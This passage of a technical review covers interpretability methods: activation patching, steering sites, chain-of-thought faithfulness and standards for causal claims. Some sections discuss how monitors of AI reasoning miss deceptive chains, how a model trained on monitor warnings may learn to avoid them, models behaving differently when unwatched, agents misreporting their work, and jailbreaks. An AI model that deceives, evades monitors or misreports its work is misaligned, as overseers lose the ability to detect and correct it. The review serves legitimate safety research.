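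*Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026), a master's project at Brown University, examines this kind of workaround directly. GPT-OSS-20B added three-digit numbers in stages. For 111 + 435, it computed 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. The researchers changed a number in the text, for example replacing 511 + 30 with 611 + 30, and checked whether the model wrote 641 next. Across all steps, the model followed the altered number only 39.3% of the time.

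When Kang and colleagues let the model continue freely and read 60 of the resulting chains, the model had explicitly corrected the error in 73% of them and carried it through to the final answer in only 3%. In the rest, it reached the correct total by adding odd extra steps or by giving an answer that didn't follow from its written working. The model may therefore have detected errors in many of the numbers it didn't follow, which weakens the case for concluding that the written steps often have no effect on the answer.

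They then replaced the activations at the altered number, one layer at a time, for the second sum. Replacing them between layers 5 and 19 mostly made the model write the altered result, while in earlier or later layers the model mostly wrote the original one. The late edits probably failed for the usual reason, that the model had already copied information about the number to later tokens. The early failures are different because an edit in the lowest layers is close to an edit of the text. It leaves the model enough layers to compare the number with its context, whereas an edit in the middle layers comes after that comparison.

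A second experiment supports this explanation. Kang and colleagues altered the number in the text again but forced the model to use attention patterns recorded from other, unaltered problems. The share of altered results rose from 21.1% to 73.3%. It was 14.7% with attention patterns from other altered problems, so fixing the attention does not by itself cause the rise. The model seems to respond to a number that looks wrong by attending to something else.

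The same step therefore looks mostly irrelevant under one intervention and mostly causal under another. We think the higher figure is the better guide to an ordinary run, because the intervention that produced it keeps the attention the model uses when nothing is wrong. However, a wrong number would not normally occur together with undisturbed attention. Only a few other steps showed a similar pattern, and it was mostly weaker.

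Altering numbers before the commitment boundary changed many answers, but the model had to answer immediately and had no chance to correct the numbers. Fewer answers might have changed if it had been allowed to continue reasoning. For monitoring, a chain of thought that contains an error but ends in the right answer is weak evidence that the model ignored its reasoning, since it may have noticed the error without mentioning it.

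### What a monitor can learn from the chain

It is hard for a monitor to tell from the text which sentences influenced the answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked at each step in nine models whether the activations already gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3 and whether that answer had appeared in the text. These two signals agreed on 61.9% of steps. In the most common mismatch, the text continued after the internal signal had stabilised. Replacing such text changed accuracy by only 0.2 points, yet three AI judges that saw only the chains mostly failed to identify these passages as this kind of continuation.

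The same study removed the answer token's direction from activations at four depths to test whether the internal signal has a causal role. In one 32-billion-parameter model on a planning task, up to 55% of answers changed between right and wrong, with the largest effect in late layers. This is weak evidence about when the model determined its answer, because removing the answer's direction just before the output would change the answer regardless of when that happened.

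In the honesty study, Yuan and colleagues tested more practically what a reader can detect. They asked Gemini 3 Flash to predict a model's recommendation from its reasoning, after cutting off any sentence that revealed the decision. Half of the reasoning chains led to honest recommendations and half to deceptive ones. Gemini's predictions were correct for about 97% of the honest chains and 53% of the deceptive ones.

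The monitor was more useful than Yuan and colleagues suggest when they describe the second figure as no better than chance. It flagged 53% of the deceptive chains and only 3% of the honest ones, so about 95% of its warnings would have been correct in this balanced sample. Its main weakness was missing nearly half of the deceptive chains. Its warnings would also be less reliable where deception is rare. If one chain in a hundred led to a deceptive recommendation, only about 15% of the flagged chains would be deceptive. Monitoring activations might catch some of the deception that isn't visible in the text, as it did for agents that later misreported their work.

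A model that monitors another model's reasoning reads a finished chain, like the models in Garcia's experiment. If it gives too much weight to the last line, it could miss a worrying earlier step when the conclusion sounds harmless. Garcia tested only answers to questions, so this remains a guess. A developer could easily check it by showing the monitor the same chain with a reassuring last line, with an alarming one and with none, and seeing whether its verdict changes.

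## Standards for choosing and reporting where to intervene

Garcia's three controls apply only to tests that corrupt a finished chain of thought. Two position papers from 2026 propose standards for causal claims about language models in general. A researcher has to specify the intervention site to meet either standard, though neither paper is mainly about where to intervene.

### What the experiment measures

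*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) asks researchers to state their estimand, intervention class and equivalence class. The estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it exactly. The intervention class is the set of changes that the researcher considers. The equivalence class is the set of hypotheses that researchers can't distinguish using the evidence. An estimand is identifiable if all the hypotheses that fit the evidence give it the same value.

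For an intervention on a set of sites $S$, a typical estimand is

$$\tau(S)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,Y(x;\,h_S\leftarrow\tilde h_S)-Y(x)\,\big].$$

Here $Y$ is the measure of the output, $\tilde h_S$ is the new activations, and the average is over some population of prompts $x$. Changing $S$ changes the estimand. If an edit changes a rhyme when applied at one token but not at the next, the two results don't conflict, because they are estimates of different effects.

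Conclusions also depend on which prompts an effect is averaged over. If an edit raises $Y$ by 1 on 60 prompts and lowers it by 1 on 40, the average effect is 0.2, although $Y$ doesn't change by 0.2 on any prompt. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, a forum post, gives two real cases. In one, a feature seemed important for completing the John and Mary sentences but was involved for only one order of the names. In the other, a steering vector had a smooth average effect but had the opposite of the intended effect on a significant fraction of examples. The post recommends reporting the variance next to the average.

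The earlier example of two tokens that carry the same fact shows what an equivalence class is. Suppose removing the fact from token $a$ leaves the output at 1. At least three hypotheses predict this:

| Hypothesis | Remove $a$ | Remove $b$ | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| the model uses only $b$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| either token is enough | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| the model uses neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After the first test, whether the model can use $a$ is not identifiable, because the answer differs between the hypotheses. The single-token experiment therefore does not show that token $a$ plays no role. All three tests together do settle the question, at least among these three hypotheses.

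### Pearl's three levels

Joshi and colleagues sort questions by a scheme of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which has three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one level does not in general support a claim at a higher one. Their running example is refusal:

| Level | Question | What the evidence supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| association | Do activations at this layer predict refusal? | refusal is readable at this layer | whether the layer computes refusal |
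| intervention | Does changing them change how often the model refuses? | the change has this effect on the tested prompts | whether this is *the* mechanism, and whether it works against new jailbreaks |
| counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak succeeded, which change would have made the model refuse? | that change would have worked in that run | other prompts |

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse.

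Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled data. This seems too strict for changes to activations, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with the changed activation, reusing the same random numbers if the model samples its words, and see what it writes. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder to verify. A researcher can't simply rerun a model "as if it had recognised the request as harmful", because nobody knows exactly which activations would have to change.

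An audit of 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals checked how well the wording matched the evidence. In 53.5% of the claims that could be scored, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supports. In a typical case, a paper runs a patching experiment and then makes a claim about "the circuit".

That figure depends heavily on judgement. Language models did most of the coding, and when seven of them repeated it under identical instructions, their figures ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%. The coding rules treat "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, while Joshi and colleagues' checklist for authors treats "X encodes Y" as a claim about association. Readers of other papers can hardly know which sense to assume when Joshi and colleagues themselves use both. Authors can avoid this ambiguity by naming the edit they made and the effect they measured.

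The checklist has seven entries: the estimand, the level of the evidence, the level of the claim, whether those two levels match, the alternatives not ruled out, the robustness tests, and the scope. For most experiments in this field, the intervention site belongs under the estimand, and the untested sites belong under the alternatives not ruled out.

### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, borrow a convention from economics, where a paper that claims a causal effect explains early on why its data can show one. They ask authors to do five things:

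1. State in the abstract whether the paper claims a cause or an association.
2. Name the strategy that supports a causal claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing them.
4. Test each core assumption, vary it, or state what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions change if the assumptions fail.

Activation patching relies on three assumptions: the patched components account for all the causal routes, the patch does not open a route that is normally inactive, and the output measure captures the behaviour of interest. Interpreting a null result at a single site depends on the first assumption, because an intact copy of the information elsewhere could produce the same result.

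Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers and found that none had a dedicated section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions in passing. Only one coder judged the papers, and they were chosen deliberately, so Lin and Liu don't offer the result as an estimate for the field. Even if the ten had been chosen at random, finding no such section would be compatible with about a quarter of all papers having one.

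Their second audit found no such section in any of 30 papers. This adds less evidence than the larger sample suggests, because the two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and an abstract usually doesn't show whether the main text has such a section. The coders also agreed poorly on how much each paper disclosed, with a kappa of 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement. Disclosure matters whatever the counts, because readers can't judge a causal claim without knowing what it assumes.

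### A patch that opens an unused route

Lin and Liu's main example of an undeclared assumption comes from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023). Ordinary patching replaces a whole activation, while subspace patching replaces only its component along one or more directions, in the hope of changing a single concept. Researchers often find these directions with distributed alignment search, which trains them until the patch produces the desired output.

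Makelov and colleagues show how such a patch can succeed along a direction that the model doesn't use. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input. It turns $x$ into three hidden values, $(h_1,h_2,h_3)=(x,0,x)$, and outputs $2h_2+h_3$, which equals $x$. The value $h_1$ varies with the input, but nothing reads it. The value $h_2$ would affect the output, but it is always 0. Only $h_3$ does any work. Here is what happens when we patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1:

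| Patched direction | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the patch transfers the answer completely without touching $h_3$. It takes the difference between the inputs in $h_1$, which has no effect on the output, and writes part of it into $h_2$, which the output depends on.

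The same thing seems to happen in GPT-2 small on the John and Mary sentences. Makelov and colleagues tried to transfer the order of the names by patching the layer 8 MLP at the last token. Patching along the trained direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name. Patching the whole MLP activation did not reduce it (−8%), and patching along only the part of the direction that can affect the MLP's output removed 13.5%. They recommend patching in the residual stream, where a trained direction kept most of its effect under the same check (127.5%, down from 140.7%).

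Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They see such directions as facts about how the network represents things. They also note that the MLP patch changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already responded to this objection, arguing that several components often share a signal, so one that shifts the preference by half matters even if it rarely flips the prediction alone.

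Wu and colleagues also object that the check can reject a faithful direction. In the copying network, they remove the part of $h_3$ that can't affect the output, and patching along the remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5. But that is because the remainder is left at its shortened length, and rescaling it to length 1 gives 5 again. The remainder of the misleading direction also gives 5 when rescaled, so the rescaled check can't distinguish the two directions in this network. It is more useful in GPT-2, where it gives clearly different results for the two trained directions.

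Lin and Liu are a little unfair in applying the lesson to the original study of the name circuit, which predates the criticism and replaced the outputs of whole attention heads. Such a patch inserts values that the head actually computed on some input, so it can't mix used and unused directions within that head.

### Where a trained direction works and the model does not

A trained direction can also make the wrong site look important. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compared trained directions with patches of the whole activation at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region in six small models. The trained direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 combinations, it changed the output even though patching the whole activation, alone or with one other region of the same layer, had no significant positive effect. Most of these effects were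 small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the entire input, but one in ten exceeded 43%.

Part of an activation can have a larger effect than the whole. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole activation. One part can therefore exceed the total only if the rest has the opposite effect, as when 3 and −2 add up to 1. Training a direction to have a larger effect favors parts like the 3. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of the whole activation, the excess nearly disappeared.

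A map made with trained directions shows where a direction can be trained to change the output. Finding where the model passes the information on requires the whole activation as a reference. The direction usually used for steering, a difference of averages, gave results close to that reference in most of these tasks. This is somewhat reassuring, but Tanyel and Ayvaz tested patching rather than steering, and only in models without chat training.

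### The best of 640

Suppose a researcher tests a vector at every combination of 32 layers, 5 token positions and 4 strengths, for a total of 640 tests. If the vector has no effect in any of them and each test has a false-positive rate of 1%, about 6 tests will still look significant.

These false hits will cluster. Each layer adds only a little to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers tend to give similar results. A chance effect may therefore cover, for example, layers 14 to 17 at one token and look like a real mechanism.

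The effect measured at the best cell is also an overestimate. If the behaviour appears in 10% of answers regardless of the intervention, and each of 640 independent cells is tested on 100 prompts, the best cell will typically reach about 20% by chance alone. On 100 new prompts, it should fall back to about 10%. Estimates of real effects also shrink on new prompts because the best cell was selected partly by luck, but they usually shrink by less.

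Brain imaging has the same problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) discusses the best-known warning, a study in which Bennett, Miller and Wolford scanned a dead salmon and found apparent brain activity, which disappeared when they corrected for the number of tests.

One way to correct for multiple tests is the Bonferroni method, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so 5% becomes 0.008% for 640 tests. This keeps the chance of any false hit below 5%, but it misses many real effects. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) instead uses the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false hits among all hits. If the limit is 10% and 50 sites are significant, we should expect up to about 5 of them to be false. That error rate is acceptable for a map of candidate sites but not for a claim about one particular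 site.

A permutation test accounts for the similarity between layers. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), a study of how a model represents demographic identity, patched each of 32 layers and compared the effects with those at a randomly chosen layer. The test randomly reverses the sign of each item's effect, using the same reversal in every layer, and records the largest result across layers. Repeating this many times shows how large the best layer's result can be by chance. However, the 240 items came from only 12 pairs. If all the items in a pair behaved alike, the experiment would have 12 independent observations, and its standard error would be about 4.5 times the value calculated by treating all 240 items as independent.

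*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), which studies sycophancy, corrects for multiple comparisons across 18 combinations of model and method. This is good practice for those 18 tests. If researchers first search for the heads or layers to test, they also need to correct for that search or run the final tests on new data.

Picking the site on one set of prompts and measuring the effect on another is a better remedy than a stricter threshold, which doesn't make the estimated effect smaller. Bajwa and Poesio, for example, chose layers on training data and drew their conclusions from other datasets. They also disclose a bias that splitting the data can't remove. They chose all their layers with difference-of-averages vectors, which gives those vectors an advantage in later comparisons.

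Prompts that share a template or a source pair should stay on the same side of the split. Otherwise, chance features of the first set will also appear in the second. If the effect fails on the second set and the researcher goes back to try another layer, that set has become part of the search and can no longer serve as an independent test.

### Seven requirements

The cases so far suggest a short list for anyone who wants to draw a conclusion about a site.

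1. Fix the site in advance, or report the whole sweep. A reader who sees only the best cell can't tell whether it was the best of 3 or of 640. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues for numerical thresholds set before the analysis, so that a failed claim can't quietly become a weaker one. The same holds for sites. If the plan named the newline and the effect turned up at the comma, the comma is a new hypothesis.

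2. Match the dose. The same multiplier can be harmless at one site and ruin the text at another. Bajwa and Poesio scaled their vectors so that a coefficient of 1 moves the average activation without the behaviour exactly onto the average with it. This is better than equal length, but vectors scaled in this way can still differ in how much they damage the text, so researchers should also compare them at equal coherence.

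3. Try random directions at the same site and the same vector at other sites. Random vectors of equal length show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model. One needs several, because they differ a good deal among themselves. Moving the real vector to a token that should be irrelevant tests whether the site matters at all. For a trained direction, add a patch of the whole activation.

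4. Intervene jointly before believing a null. *Readable, Faithful, Used* notes that a patch at one layer may miss information that the model repeats across many layers, and tokens can hold copies too. Nobody can test every combination, but a hypothesis usually suggests which ones matter, such as all the tokens that mention the fact. It also helps to show that the vector works somewhere.

5. Report the extraction site and the application site separately. With two candidate tokens, four runs are enough: each vector at each token. If the result follows the vector, the difference lies in what the researcher extracted. If it follows the token, it lies in where the model can use the edit.

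6. Explain what happens to cached tokens. Suppose a program edits the prompt during the prefill and then switches the edit off. With a cache, later tokens keep reading the edited keys and values. Without one, the program recomputes the prompt at each step and the edit vanishes after the first new token. Code that edits "the last position" has a similar trap. During the prefill this is the last prompt token, but with a cache it is every new token after that.

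7. Check that the edited activations are ones the model could produce. Their length isn't enough. In the copying network, the misleading patch gives hidden values of length 3.7, between the 1.4 and 7.1 of the two ordinary runs, but it sets $h_2$ to 2, and $h_2$ is never anything but 0 in normal use. One should therefore compare the values along the edited direction, and the activations further on, with those from ordinary text. An abnormal value doesn't matter much if the aim is only to control the model. It does if the aim is to explain what the model normally does.

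The first three standards apply to nearly every experiment. The fourth matters most for null results, and the fifth for steering. An exploratory study can skip several of them if it presents the site it finds as a candidate.

### Three claims from one result

Take the harmfulness vector, which researchers extracted at the end of the request and which made chat models refuse harmless requests. One could describe that result in three ways:

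| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Adding this vector at these sites makes this model refuse more harmless requests. | unsteered runs, random vectors of equal length, and prompts that played no part in choosing the site or strength |
| The model uses its activation at the end of the request when it decides whether to refuse. | patches between closely matched harmful and harmless requests, in both directions, plus a test that separates a changed judgement from changed wording |
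| This representation is the mechanism by which the model refuses harmful requests. | removing it wherever it occurs stops these refusals and little else, no other route takes over, and this also holds for new kinds of request and for jailbreaks |

Steering alone can support the first claim, that the vector is what Joshi and colleagues call a control handle. The reply inversion test is part of the evidence for the second claim, but it also relies on adding a vector, so it can't show how much an ordinary refusal depends on that token.

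The third claim combines necessity with uniqueness, but something can be necessary without being the whole mechanism, as each token is in the earlier example with the minimum. A single jailbreak that works by another route would also make the claim false as stated, so most authors would do better to make only the second claim and add the conditions under which they tested it.

### What a safety claim needs besides

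A developer may want to report that a model lacks some mechanism, for example that recognising a test doesn't make it behave better. A non-significant result can't show this. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) notes of its own negative controls that correcting for many tests makes it harder to declare an effect, but doesn't establish that the effect is zero. A strict correction therefore lowers the risk of a false discovery but raises the risk of falsely reassuring readers that a mechanism is absent.

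A developer who claims that an effect is absent should state how small an effect would be harmless, then show that the data exclude anything larger. If a behaviour occurs in none of 300 independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. Excluding a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without the behaviour, and even then the conclusion applies only to prompts like those tested.

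The search should also find a mechanism when there is one. To test this, a developer could train a copy of the model to have the unwanted behaviour, then ask a second team that doesn't know where the mechanism is to locate it with the same sweep. Failure would show that the method is too weak, but success would be weaker evidence that it works, since a mechanism that was just trained in may be easier to find than one that developed on its own.

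A monitor has to give the right warning often enough under the conditions of use, but it doesn't have to read the cause of the behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes performed very differently under different conditions. Three of the five perfectly separated honest from deceptive examples held out from their training data. On one new set of scenarios, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.992, but as in the training data, the honest and deceptive examples had identical answers and differed only in the system prompt. On another set, where the answers themselves were honest or deceptive, the best probe reached 0.706.

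AUROC measures only how well a monitor ranks examples, but a monitor in use needs a threshold. Someone has to choose that threshold before deployment and report how many real cases it misses and how many false alarms it raises. If the developer later trains the model on the monitor's warnings, they need to measure both figures again, since the model may learn to avoid triggering warnings without stopping the behaviour.

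A steering vector meant to correct unwanted behaviour needs testing on examples that already show that behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio note that they did not do this in any of their steering runs.

None of the seven requirements covers these points. Tanyel and Ayvaz likewise say that their own check removes one source of overstatement but doesn't show that a mechanism is complete or that a model is safe.

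### Cost, closed models and usefulness

The obvious objection is the amount of compute required. Testing 640 cells on 100 prompts takes 64,000 runs, and joint interventions add more. This is feasible for single-token answers. *Readable, Faithful, Used* put 33 copies of each prompt in one batch, one for every layer and one for the control, and ran the whole sweep in a single pass. Tanyel and Ayvaz's check needs at most five patched passes per pair of prompts at each site. Long answers that another model has to judge take much more compute. For these, a researcher can screen sites with a coarse grid or a gradient approximation and run the full controls on only a few. If even that takes too much compute, the researcher can still list the sites tried and make a narrower claim.

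Outsiders who can reach a closed model only through its text can't edit its activations, so they can't repeat the developer's experiment. Developers could still report where they intervened, including the relative depth of the layers, the tokens and the steps, and how strongly, without releasing any weights. Others could then try the method on open models, which would test the method but not the claim about the closed model. To check that claim, readers have to rely on the developer or on an outside auditor with access to the model's internals. A safety claim that matters to the public seems a good reason to grant such access.

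Lin and Liu also consider the worry that researchers would fill a compulsory section on assumptions with standard phrases. Some probably would. Lin and Liu suggest that reviewers look for assumptions that could turn out false and for tests that could show it. The sentence "we assume that no token before the newline still holds the rhyme" easily meets this standard because readers can see how to check it.

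The more fundamental objection is that usefulness matters more than identification. Joshi and colleagues discuss a 2025 proposal by Neel Nanda and others to judge interpretability by success on well-chosen practical tasks that stand in for the final goal. If a vector reliably makes a model safer, it may not matter whether the model normally uses that direction. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on such a task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the task but fail on the final goal.

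That reply is right about extrapolation, but its standard is too high when direct testing is possible. A company that can try its monitor on a large sample of real traffic, and keep checking it, doesn't need to know why it works. But there is little real data on behaviour that is rare, or that a model shows only when it believes nobody is watching. Confidence in those cases has to come from an argument that the test and the real case involve the same mechanism. The choice of site is part of that argument, because a vector that lowers deception in a test by disturbing the first word of the answer may not reduce deception by an agent that has been working towards a false report for ten calls.
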